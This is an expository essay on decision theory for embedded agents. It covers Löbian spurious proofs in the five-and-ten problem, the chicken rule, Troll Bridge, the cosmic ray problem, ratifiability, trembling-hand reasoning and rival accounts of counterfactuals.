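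That is enough to bring back the Löbian proof. Let S be the statement that the twin's reasoning settles on the $5, so that the twin takes the $5 unless its bit flips. Suppose the agent can prove S. Taking the $5 is then worth 5(1 − ε) and taking the $10 is worth 10ε, so the $5 is better. The agent settles on the $5 if it finds no conflicting function, and does so by default if it finds one. Its twin runs the same code, so it settles on the $5 too. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and Löb's theorem then makes S provable. Gurkenglas's figure of nearly $10 is correct for twins who have both settled on the $10, but nothing in the proposal makes them settle on it.

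Allowing faults to occur earlier, during the reasoning itself, does not help either. Suppose the twin's program specifies the $5 but the twin ends up with the $10 with probability δ, for whatever reason. The $5 is then worth 5(1 − δ) to the agent and the $10 is worth 10δ, so the agent prefers the $5 until δ reaches one third, which would require extremely unreliable hardware.

### The chicken rule

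Garrabrant suggested two repairs. An agent that finds two conflicting functions could expose the conflict by taking an action on which they disagree, or it could use a proof system that cannot prove what the agent does. He thought that both repairs led to the chicken rule, and that an agent with this rule hardly needed the rest of Gurkenglas's machinery.

The rule comes first in the agent's program:

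1. For each action, look for a proof that the agent doesn't take it. If there is one, take that action.
2. Otherwise, look for a proof of what each action pays.
3. Take the action with the highest proven payoff.

Suppose the agent's theory proves that it doesn't take the $10. The agent finds this proof in step 1 and takes the $10. Since that is a finite computation, the theory also proves that the agent takes the $10, which is a contradiction. So if the theory is consistent, it contains no proof that the agent refuses either bill. The agent therefore never acts on such a proof, but the instruction to do so in step 1 makes its action unprovable.

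Without such a proof, the spurious ranking can't arise in the simple five-and-ten universe. The theory proves from the universe's code that taking the $10 yields 10. If it also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, which a consistent theory can't do. So the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10.

The commenter Shmi couldn't see how an agent could act contrary to its own algorithm, and thought that an agent whose analysis gives the wrong answer needs a better analyser. Nesov answered that the algorithm can contain a table that assigns an action to every possible prediction about itself, and the programmer doesn't have to write "do as predicted" in each row. If every row contradicts its prediction, the analyser fails to produce a prediction, and a better analyser would fail too.

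The argument for the rule relies on deductive closure, which means that whatever follows from the theory's theorems is also a theorem. But a real program has found only some of the proofs at any moment. Garrabrant's example is a theorem prover that works in a random order and fails to prove "I take the $5" but does prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". A check for the first sentence finds nothing, but the second completes the Löbian loop just as well. The same problem can arise without such a conjunction. For example, an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it may prove that it will picture a 5, and that it would picture a 10 if it took the $10, without ever drawing the conclusion that would trigger the rule.

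In a comment under *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, cousin_it notes that the rule is unnecessary for agents in modal logic or with a halting oracle (an imaginary device that can report whether any given search will ever end). Demski describes a suitable design in the thread under *Decision Theory*. The agent looks for the highest payoff it can prove an action yields, rather than for any proof that ranks the actions. In the five-and-ten problem, it proves that the $10 yields 10 and takes it. A spurious proof that the $10 yields nothing would make no difference, because the agent acts on the best proven payoff. Fallenstein's agent with a fixed goal is similar and was immune for the same reason.

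### When the machine may not obey the rule

The chicken rule is code, so it constrains only a machine that runs it correctly. If the hardware might fail, how much effect the rule still has depends on what the agent's proofs are about.

Hardware faults change nothing if the proofs are about the program's output. That output is a mathematical fact, whether or not any machine computes it properly, and the rule still prevents a consistent theory from proving what the output is. But the money Emmy gets depends on what her arm does, so at some point she has to reason about the arm.

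One step in the argument for the chicken rule fails if the proofs are about the arm. Suppose the theory proves that the arm won't take the $10. The program then commands the arm to take it. Previously this produced a contradiction, but now the arm may fail to carry out the command. The theory can therefore prove that the arm won't take the $10 and remain consistent, as long as it also proves that this failure will happen. For example, a robot whose arm has jammed short of the $10 can prove that it won't take the $10, and the chicken rule then makes it keep trying, even though the $5 is within easy reach.

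More often, the agent will be unsure whether its arm works. The theory then proves nothing about which bill the arm takes, so the rule doesn't apply. Gurkenglas's idea is right to this extent, since the original spurious proof is also unavailable: it depended on certainty that the agent would not take the $10.

However, a similar proof can take its place. Consider the original agent, which takes the $5 if it proves that the $5 is better and otherwise defaults to the $10. Let P be the statement that the agent gets $5 if its arm takes the $5 and nothing if its arm takes the $10. If P has a proof, the program outputs 5, so the arm takes the $10 only through a fault. Suppose the agent also knows that any such fault would leave it with nothing. Then it can prove that P is true if P has a proof, so by Löb's theorem P is provable and the program outputs 5. The claim about the $10 is not vacuous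 this time, because the arm might take it, but the agent is using a fact about malfunctions to decide what to do deliberately.

The chicken rule has a similar problem. It guarantees that the theory can't rule out the agent's taking the $10, so the agent takes the $10 in some world that the theory allows. But if the program's normal steps lead to the $5, the agent takes the $10 in that world because step 1 succeeded, meaning that it found a proof that it would refuse the $10. Such a proof exists only if the theory is inconsistent. The chicken rule therefore keeps the action possible by allowing for an inconsistent theory, much as doubt about hardware does by allowing for a broken machine.

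### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* is a decision problem about an agent that crosses a bridge only if something is wrong with its reasoning. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The payoff is 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying put, and −10 for being on the bridge when it explodes. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and Peano Arithmetic, the theory the agent uses for its proofs, is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, a rule that resists ordinary spurious proofs.

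Mathematicians generally believe that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge is safe. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that X is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays at least 0. By line 1, its theory also proves that crossing pays −10. Crossing can't pay both amounts, so the theory proves that the agent doesn't cross.
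4. It then follows vacuously that crossing pays 10, so the theory proves this too. It can also check that an agent with such a proof will cross. The theory therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so it is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. Lines 2 to 5 show that if X is provable, then X is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

The agent now has a proof that crossing pays −10 and another that staying pays 0, and it stays.

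This version of the proof draws on comments under the post. One supplied line 4, which Demski had left out. Another objected that Demski first supposes that the agent crosses and then applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition, which isn't valid in general. The version above avoids this problem by first supposing that X is provable and applying the theorem only after discharging both suppositions.

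Demski credits the result to Sam Eisenstat, whose original example had no troll. In *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, action 1 yields 10 if Peano Arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that action 1 yields 10, but the theory proves instead that action 1 yields 0. Eisenstat was arguing against a conjecture from a MIRI workshop that proof lengths could identify at least some genuine counterfactuals. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to revive the conjecture with a different measure of length, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too.

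Eisenstat locates the problem in the step that corresponds to line 3, where the argument reasons from the agent's action back to the proof search that must have caused it. This inference is valid, but someone who asks what would happen if the agent crossed usually wants to hold the causes fixed and follow the effects. Eisenstat compares this with causal models, in which one evaluates an action by cutting the links to its causes, and says that logic has no good equivalent yet.

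Demski's concern is that this agent is certain the bridge would explode, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also seems to reason as if crossing the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't regard the refusal to cross as a mistake in itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its theory is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

### The bridge for an agent with probabilities

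An agent that weighs risks ought to do better. If it thinks its logic is probably sound, it should accept a small chance of an explosion for a large chance of gaining 10. With these payoffs, it should cross whenever it assigns a probability above 1/2 to its logic being sound.

Demski's probabilistic agent assigns probability 1 to whatever its theory proves and 0 to whatever its theory refutes. It follows a probabilistic version of the chicken rule: if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, and if it assigns probability 0 to staying, it stays. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

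Suppose X is provable and the agent crosses. Either crossing had the higher expected payoff or the agent gave it probability 0. Since X is provable, the agent is certain that crossing pays −10, which is less than it gets by staying. So it must have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge. X is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent is then certain that crossing pays −10, so it stays.

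Demski notes that the agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit. The agent has a proof that crossing leads to the explosion, so it doesn't weigh the risk. An agent that did would cross for a gain of 10 unless it was almost certain that its own logic was faulty.

The agent meets the conditions of the argument from self-doubt. If its theory is consistent, it can't rule out either action. The expected value of each action is defined, and the agent's doubt about its own reasoning is justified because no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. The agent still gets the value of crossing wrong because, given that it crosses, it assigns all of the probability to the explanation that its reasoning has failed.

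Uncertainty about its hardware can lead this agent to cross, but only if the troll doesn't punish accidental crossings. Suppose the agent's legs sometimes carry it across by accident. A crossing then has a third possible explanation, under which the bridge holds. The agent can no longer infer "the bridge exploded" from "the agent crossed", so Löb's theorem can't be applied. Crossing always has nonzero probability, so the clause that the troll punishes never applies. The agent expects 10 from crossing, so it crosses. If the troll does punish accidents, the bridge explodes under every remaining explanation, and the proof works again. The probability of an accident makes no difference in either case.

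Demski makes the troll strict in this way for agents that explore at random. A coin landing heads is also a dumb reason to cross, so the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by exploring, as well as when the theory is inconsistent. If the agent has proved that crossing is bad, it crosses only by exploring or because of the chicken rule, and both lead to an explosion. The proof then works as before. Demski claims that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then one day find the proof and stop, but he leaves out the details.

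A simple reinforcement learner, which repeats actions that were rewarded in the past and doesn't reason about proofs, can learn not to cross if the troll punishes exploration, because every exploratory crossing ends badly. But if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it crosses on purpose, finds that it is safe and keeps crossing. Whether it learns to cross therefore depends on its initial beliefs, while the agent that finds the Löbian proof refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start.

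### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent was right. One put the reasoning into plain English: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that this was a fair summary and that the reasoning wasn't obviously pathological. He has also met defenders of proof-based decision theory who think it makes sense for the agent to see its action as controlling whether arithmetic is consistent.

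Demski counters with a chess example. Suppose you can force checkmate in four moves by putting your queen in danger. You reason that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the sequence, so you decide not to try. Demski objects to this reasoning because you imagined the move to find out whether it was good. The commenter replied that such reasoning can be sensible. If your play varies from day to day and your last few moves were bad, you should avoid positions that need precise play.

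Demski conceded much of this. A move that looks foolish on independent grounds can be evidence that you will play badly afterwards. But he maintained that it makes no sense to expect bad play after a move if the only reason for thinking the move foolish is the bad play you expect to follow. He thought the purely logical agent might avoid this circularity, because it already has a reason not to cross, which is that it can't prove the bridge is safe. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it is allowed to take risks. It thinks crossing is foolish only because of a proof that begins by assuming that it thinks so.

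Another commenter argued that the agent errs by reasoning like a spectator. A spectator who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its reasoning is broken and expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding whether to cross, so it should consider only what its crossing would cause.

The case for refusing to cross is convincing for an agent that may act only on proofs, but much weaker for the probabilistic agent. A different program in the same position would cross and collect 10, because the troll would not blow up the bridge. The probabilistic agent's belief about the bridge is accurate for an agent with its code, and this is a reason to doubt the code.

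### Ways of getting across

Demski's agent stays if the two payoffs are equal, and later work attaches Stuart Armstrong's name to a different Löbian problem. Readers have therefore asked how much such details matter.

One of them, whom Demski calls Stuart, pointed out that the logical argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no useful proof. Demski responded by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. With this change, the agent again concludes that crossing would be a disaster.

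The problem Armstrong discussed is about self-trust. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recount in *Understanding Trust* that Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. They add that Armstrong noticed the theorem doesn't stop agents that reason with probabilities. Probabilities don't help Demski's agent at the bridge, because it is still certain of anything it has proved.

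Limiting the length of proofs doesn't solve the problem either. One commenter suggested that Löb's theorem shouldn't apply to an agent that can find only finitely many proofs, and Demski referred to Critch's work on the bounded case. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if it finds a proof, within a length limit k, that the other will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, although each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. The circularity that traps the twins at $5 helps the FairBots cooperate, even though their resources are finite.

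Another suggestion was that the agent should stop thinking before it finds the proof, or discard a line of thought that turns out to be harmful. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when most of its other beliefs are still unreliable. Telling in advance which thoughts would be harmful is a harder problem than the bridge problem itself.

A more technical proposal, *passing troll bridge*, loosens the connection between proof and belief by limiting how much each trader in a logical inductor can bet at a time. In a standard logical inductor, once a proof appears that crossing is bad, a trader can bet an enormous amount on it without risk and so move the market price to match. The troll in this version punishes only exploration, and the payoffs are 1 for crossing safely, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying. A wealthy trader called the "enforcer"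 buys bets on a safe crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, which keeps the expected payoff of crossing just above that of staying. The agent therefore crosses, the enforcer's bets usually pay out, and the traders on the other side lose money on average. The agent would go on crossing even if it saw a proof that the bridge would explode, so the crucial step "if this is provable, it is true" fails and no such proof appears.

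The result depends on an unproved claim about gamblers with unequal bankrolls and on the agent not receiving its evidence in a misleading order. Its author calls the design hacky. Demski objects in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that it rewards worse beliefs. By every other standard, an agent should move its probabilities closer to what it has proved, but here a small improvement of that kind would make it refuse the bridge again.

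Demski's own proposal keeps the agent's beliefs strict and separates them from its counterfactuals. The agent has one estimate of what it would learn if it found out that it had crossed, and another of what would happen if it crossed. He thinks the two should agree in every situation that actually arises, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. But they may differ inside a hypothetical. Suppose the agent's counterfactual estimate for crossing is 10, and consider the hypothetical in which it has proved that crossing yields −10. The proof lowers the first estimate but need not change the second, so the agent still crosses for a good reason, and the bridge holds. Proving that crossing yields −10 would therefore not make it true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the first estimate can also stay at 10. As of 2021, Demski had not worked out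 a rule that makes the two estimates agree in practice while leaving them free to differ in the hypothetical.

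## When an unusual action is evidence of a hardware fault

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent supposes that it has crossed and infers that its logic must have failed. An agent can draw the same kind of conclusion about its circuits without a troll or Löb's theorem, as in Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic ray example. The agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It is unlikely but possible that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits, in which case it might go right. But it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. Going right therefore looks terrible to the agent, so it goes left.

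They think you have gone wrong if this reasoning alone is why you always go left. If the right-hand path ended at a cliff, you would have a reason to go left even in a world without cosmic rays. Here, the only thing you know against the right-hand path is that you would have to be damaged to take it, and that is true only because you always go left.

### One dollar or a hundred

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which proposes a rival to both EDT and CDT, seems to have been the first paper to state the problem, a year earlier. It first presents the cosmic ray as a defence of EDT. Suppose that Eve, an EDT agent, can take $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. She can't condition on taking the $100, so she leaves it out of the comparison and takes the $1. Defenders of EDT answer that she can never be so certain, because a stray cosmic ray could make her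 take the $100.

Yudkowsky and Soares designed their Cosmic Ray Problem to show that this defence fails. Eve again chooses between $1 and $100. With a very small probability q, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns this has happened, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

Suppose Eve believes that she always takes the $1 unless a ray interferes. She then reasons that if she takes the $100, a ray has hit her, and she gains $100 but loses $1,000. Because she expects a net loss of $900, she takes the $1. Her belief is also accurate, since she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her, and she does lose $900 on those occasions.

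If Eve instead always takes the $100 unless a ray interferes, she ends up with the $1 only after a hit. The $1 then looks like a loss of $999, so she takes the $100, and this habit also confirms itself. The bills, the rays and the hospital's prices are the same in both cases, so what Eve does depends only on what she already believed about herself.

### How much doubt about the choice is enough

Let ε be the probability that Eve means to take the $100, and suppose that rays are equally likely whatever she means to do. She can end up with the $100 in two ways. Either she means to take it and no ray hits her, which has probability ε(1 − q), or she means to take the $1 and a ray reverses her action, which has probability (1 − ε)q. So

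P(ray | $100) = (1 − ε)q / [ε(1 − q) + (1 − ε)q].

If ε is 0, so that Eve can take the $100 only by accident, this ratio is q/q, which is 1 however small q is. If an engineer shielded Eve's circuits and made q a million times smaller, Eve would take the $100 a million times less often but would still value it at −$900. If the engineer removed the risk completely, the ratio would be 0/0 and Eve would have no estimate at all, so her bad estimate comes from doubt about her hardware.

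If ε is above 0, the two explanations compete. The $100 is worth 100 − 1000 × P(ray | $100). When Eve usually means to take the $1, the $1 is worth almost exactly $1, because a ray is hardly ever the reason she has it. The $100 therefore looks better once P(ray | $100) is below 0.099. When ε and q are both small, that probability is close to q/(ε + q), so the condition is

ε > q(1/0.099 − 1), or about 9.1q.

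With q at one in a million, the figures are as follows.

| Chance that Eve means to take the $100 | Chance of a ray, given that she takes it | What the $100 looks worth | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −$900 | $1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | −$400 | $1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.091 | $9.09 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | $99.00 | $100 |

If Eve has no randomizer and ε is her uncertainty about herself, only the first row can last. As with Emmy, acting on her estimate either proves her expectation about herself wrong, which raises ε to nearly 1, or confirms it, which lowers ε to 0.

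Eve is therefore trapped only if her ε starts below about 1 in 110,000. Emmy got into this trap by examining herself carefully, which reduces ε and leaves q unchanged. To avoid it, Eve's doubt about what she will decide has to be about nine times as large as her doubt about her circuits.

### Whether a stray event means damage

One could object that a single stray error need not mean the robot is generally unreliable. A cosmic ray can turn one pixel of a photograph white without breaking the camera, and a robot that goes right because of one flipped bit may otherwise work correctly.

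The objection is correct about many faults. Let D be the average further cost of a fault that leads Eve to take the $100. If she always means to take the $1, the $100 looks worth 100 − D, so she avoids it only if D is more than $99. If a check-up costs $1,000, that means more than 9.9% of these faults must require one. If only 5% did, the $100 would look worth $50, and Eve would take it even though she had expected to do so only by accident.

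The inference also depends on which faults would produce this particular action. Severe damage seldom results in anything as orderly as picking up the other bill, but a flipped bit in the command that selects the bill results in exactly that. Suppose the two kinds of fault are equally common, but severe damage leads Eve to take the $100 only once in a hundred times. Given that she takes it, the chance of severe damage is 1 in 101. If only severe damage requires a check-up, D is about $9.90, which is far too little to keep her from taking the $100.

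But the harm needed also depends on how much the two options differ in value. If the choice were between $99 and $100, an average cost of just over $1 per fault would be enough, which is about one check-up per thousand faults. For a difference of G dollars, the condition for small ε and q becomes ε > q(D/G − 1). An agent with a settled habit is therefore most likely to miss small improvements. Demski and Garrabrant's example of insanity makes D very large, but a much milder fault has the same effect when the options differ little in value.

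An unusual action can also be evidence that there was a good reason for it, as with the professor who considered slashing his own tyres. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, someone who picks up $1 instead of $100 may have met a strange man buying $1 bills for $1,000. If Eve, who normally takes the $100, reasoned this way, she would take the $1 and find no one to buy it.

### Judging intentions instead of actions

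Eve has so far compared the two things her hand might do. She could compare what she might intend instead. If she intends to take the $100, she usually gets it, but with probability q she gets $1 and a hospital bill. The two intentions are worth

$100: 100(1 − q) + (1 − 1000)q = 100 − 1099q

$1: 1(1 − q) + (100 − 1000)q = 1 − 901q.

These are equal when q is one half, and for any smaller q she should intend to take the $100. The check-up costs her 1000q on average whichever she intends, so it no longer affects the choice. If q were above one half, rays would reverse her actions more often than not, so she should intend to take the bill she doesn't want.

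The separation of deciding from doing goes back to Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) gave evidential decision theory its classic form. Skyrms (1990) recounts in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that examples like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that his theory sometimes ranked options wrongly. In Newcomb's problem, you may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. Yesterday a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is excellent evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the opaque box. In a later chapter, *Decision*, Jeffrey says that actions in such problems are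 mere symptoms of conditions that you would promote or prevent if you could. If Eve always means to take the $1, her taking the $100 is a symptom of this kind.

In the book's second edition, Jeffrey added a remedy called ratifiability. Skyrms informally defines a ratifiable act as one that is optimal if chosen. To test a decision, you suppose you have made it and ask whether performing some other act would then be better. If you have decided to take only the opaque box, the million is probably there, and taking both boxes would get you $1,000 more, so the decision fails. If you have decided to take both, the opaque box is probably empty, but taking both is still $1,000 better, so the decision passes. Jeffrey could thus recommend taking both boxes without explicitly mentioning causes.

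Jeffrey's test requires an agent that can imagine deciding on one act but performing another. A cosmic ray makes this possible, but the test doesn't help Eve, because both of her possible decisions pass it. If she has decided on the $1, she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her, so she would expect to lose $900 by taking it. If she has decided on the $100, she would expect to lose $999 by taking the $1. In Newcomb's problem, the slip between decision and act is just a way of comparing two acts while the contents of the box stay the same, whereas a slip by Eve also means a $1,000 bill. Comparing the two decisions directly favours the $100, but Jeffrey's test doesn't make that comparison.

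Comparing intentions also has limits. If Eve is certain that she will intend to take the $1, the value of intending to take the $100 is 0/0, so the original problem recurs at the level of intentions. If a ray can strike while she is forming the intention, and she would intend to take the $100 only if this happened, then the intention is as sure a sign of damage as the action was. She could go back to an earlier stage of her reasoning, but a ray can disrupt any stage of a physical agent's reasoning.

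Yudkowsky and Soares give a case in which the harmful correlation does not come from slips. Eve has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things holds: the rumour is false and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying proves that the house has no termites and refusing proves that it does, so Eve pays, even though her payment has no effect on termites. She would still pay if she compared intentions, because her intention to pay is equally good evidence about the house.

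### Treating the unusual action as a harmless slip

Game theorists faced a similar problem with moves that perfectly rational players would never make. A player's best plan can depend on what would follow such a move, but if the move has probability zero, conditioning on it gives no answer. In 1975 Reinhard Selten suggested imagining that each player's hand may tremble, so that at every point in the game the player has a small chance of making each unintended move, independently of what happens elsewhere. The theorist works out how everyone should play given these chances, then lets them shrink to zero. Ratifiability is closely related to this idea, and Shin's *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs* cites Selten's paper.

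Applied to Eve, the idea is that if she took the $100 by accident, nothing else would be wrong with her. D is then zero, so she values the $100 at $100 and takes it, even if she had been certain that she meant to take the $1. The size of q makes no difference. This result depends on the assumption that slips are harmless. A positive probability of taking the $100 isn't enough, since the original cosmic ray also provided that.

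Game theorists have objected that an unexpected move may show that the person who made it is a different kind of player than expected. Suppose Ann and Bob take turns deciding whether to stop or continue a game, with these payoffs.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | $2 | $0 |
| Ann continues, Bob stops | $1 | $3 |
| Both continue, then Ann stops | $4 | $2 |
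| Both continue, then Ann continues again | $3 | $5 |

If Ann gets a second turn, she should stop, because she gets $4 by stopping and $3 by continuing. Bob expects this, so he would stop on his turn and take $3 instead of $2. Ann expects that, so she stops at once and takes $2 instead of $1. But suppose she continues. If Bob thinks her hand slipped, he expects her to stop next time, so he stops now. If he thinks she always continues, he should continue too and collect $5. If t is the probability that she always continues, his expected payoff from continuing is 5t + 2(1 − t) dollars, which is more than $3 when t is above one third.

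Suppose that slips happen once in a thousand moves and that one player in a thousand always continues. After Ann's surprising move, t is about one half, and Bob should continue. He should treat her move as a slip and stop only if players who always continue are less than half as common as slips. As in Eve's case, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, however small both are. Selten's method assigns zero probability to players who always continue from the start.

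It also treats a player's mistakes at different times as unrelated. That is reasonable for a finger that hits the wrong button, but a damaged circuit will still be damaged when the agent makes its next decision. An agent that treats every fault as a slip will therefore ignore some faults it should repair.

### Supposing a local change

CDT also has Eve suppose that she takes the $100 with nothing else wrong, but it reaches this by holding fixed whatever her action doesn't cause. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the general formula:

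U(A) = Σ_K P(K)·u(A, K),

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. In the Cosmic Ray Problem there are two such hypotheses, that a ray has hit and that it hasn't. Yudkowsky and Soares call their CDT agent Carl. For him, the $100 is worth 100(1 − q) − 900q, or 100 − 1000q, and the $1 is worth 1 − 1000q. The $100 is better by exactly $99 whatever q is and whatever Carl has done before. If someone told Carl that he takes the $100 only when a ray hits him, he would ignore the warning, take the $100 and prove it false. Troll Bridge is just as easy for an agent that evaluates its actions in this way, as *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* observes.

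A test from Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* supports Carl. Gallow warns against confusing control over what you have reason to believe with control over the world, and recommends judging the choice as someone better informed would. An observer who knew whether a ray had hit Eve would want her to have the $100 in either case, because she would have $100 instead of $1 if it hadn't, and would lose $900 instead of $999 if it had. Taking the $100 gives Eve evidence that a ray has hit her, but it doesn't cause a ray to hit her.

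If Carl will in fact take the $1, it is less clear what he is supposing when he supposes that he takes the $100. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment explains David Lewis's answer, which is to consider the possible worlds most like ours in which Carl takes the $100. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature together guarantee that he takes the $1, so any world where he takes the $100 must have a different past or different laws. On Lewis's account, the nearest such worlds match ours until shortly before the action, when a "small miracle" violates our laws and a few of Carl's neurons fire differently. The laws then hold again, and he reaches for the other bill. His past stays almost entirely the same, so it contains no ray.

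However, a few neurons firing without a lawful cause is much like the effect of a cosmic ray. If the nearest small miracle were a stray particle in Carl's brain, he would need the hospital in that world too. The rule is to imagine a small departure from the actual course of events, but it doesn't specify which one. Carl gets the answer $100 because someone has listed "ray" as a separate cause of his action and told him to hold it fixed. An embedded agent would have to decide for itself where in its circuitry the imagined change takes place.

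Arif Ahmed's bets, which Kment discusses, raise a further difficulty for agents who believe that the past determines their actions. Suppose you must either raise your arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that you keep it down. Raising your arm pays $10 if P is true and costs $1 if it is false. Keeping it down pays $1 if P is true and costs $10 if it is false.

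If you are certain of determinism, you know that raising your arm will lose $1 and keeping it down will win $1. But you can't influence yesterday, so CDT assigns P the same probability p whichever you do. Raising your arm then has an expected value of 11p − 1 dollars and keeping it down 11p − 10, so CDT recommends raising it, which loses $1.

A second bet is about the small miracle itself. You are confident that a deterministic law L holds, and you score 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. You should assert L, but on Lewis's account, denying L never looks worse than asserting it. If L is true and you are going to assert it, then with yesterday held fixed, you could have denied L only if a small miracle had broken it, and your denial would then have been true.

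Kment responds with a mixture of the two theories, on which you should evaluate an option by assuming that it is compatible with all the facts your decision doesn't affect. So you should reason as EDT does to the extent that you think these facts determine your action, and as CDT does to the extent that you think they don't. This rule gives the right answer in Ahmed's bets, but it causes a problem for a machine. The code, the input and the presence or absence of a ray together determine what a deterministic program's body does. If Carl were such a program and were certain of this, the rule would make him reason like Eve, and a habit of taking the $1 would again make taking the $100 look like a loss of $900.

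This mixture leaves out a difference between the two problems. If you raised your arm, P would be false and you would lose $1, whatever made you raise it. Eve pays for a check-up if a ray made her take the $100, but not if she chose to take it, so the evidence against taking it depends on an explanation that her own choice would make false.

Gallow shows that an agent can't avoid these questions by holding its entire past fixed. In his example, one of two presents, yours or your sister's, contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. An oracle tells you that the toy is in whichever present you will decorate with a sticker, and you put the sticker on your own. If you had put it on your sister's, and the oracle had still said the same thing and been right, she would have had the toy. But putting a sticker on a present can't change what is in it. Gallow instead imagines that your choice doesn't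 depend on anything before it, and works out what would follow. He takes for granted that this is the supposition that matters for rational choice, but Emmy isn't separate from her surroundings in this way.

*Functional Decision Theory* places the change in the output of the agent's program instead of in the agent's body. A ray would reverse that output as it would any other, so taking the $100 has an expected value of 100 − 1099q and taking the $1 has one of 1 − 901q, the same as for Eve's two intentions. The agent doesn't condition on its program's output, so it can consider outputs that it is certain its program won't produce. But it needs a map of everything in the world that depends on that output, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to work out such a map is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

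### When the agent should infer damage

An agent can still be right to treat its own behaviour as evidence of a fault. If Eve remembers deciding on the $1 and then finds the $100 in her hand, she should go to the hospital, because her decision can't be what put it there. While she is still deciding, though, her decision could be what leads her to take the $100.

Sometimes an agent should infer damage before it acts. Breathing compressed air at depth can impair a diver's judgement, an effect called nitrogen narcosis. If a diver forty metres down notices that taking out his mouthpiece seems like a good idea, he should suspect narcosis and go up. He has the urge before he acts, and it remains evidence of narcosis whatever he does next. Even without narcosis, he should keep the mouthpiece in because he needs it to breathe.

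A robot at Demski and Garrabrant's fork could be in a similar position. If its error log shows that the memory it used to choose a direction has been failing, it has good reason to distrust its plan, whether the plan is to go right or left.

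## When an action is evidence about which program one is

An agent whose hardware works perfectly can still be unsure which program it runs. Its action is then evidence about its code, just as Eve's action was evidence of a cosmic ray. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, once favoured building this into decision theory, so that an agent considers acting differently by supposing that it had different code all along.

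Taylor begins with a robot that learns its source code is a program called A. The robot believes it can do either X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time, and A returns X. The robot would still like to think it could have done Y. But with the same code and observations, that would require A to return Y, and the robot has just computed that A returns X. Taylor calls such an impossible world a logical counterfactual, and Demski and Garrabrant would call it a counterlogical. She doubts that there can be a good theory of these worlds, because anyone who reasons about one for long enough reaches a contradiction. She describes two ways to do without them.

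### No fact about the other action

Counterfactual nonrealism is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know which action it will take, so it can consider statements such as "if I do Y, I get at least this much" and pick the action with the best guarantee. Afterwards it knows that it did X, so every such statement about Y is vacuously true.

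In the five-and-ten problem, Emmy chooses the action with the highest payoff she can prove, so she takes the $10. An agent following the same rule does not cross in Troll Bridge, and Taylor accepts that this is a problem for nonrealism.

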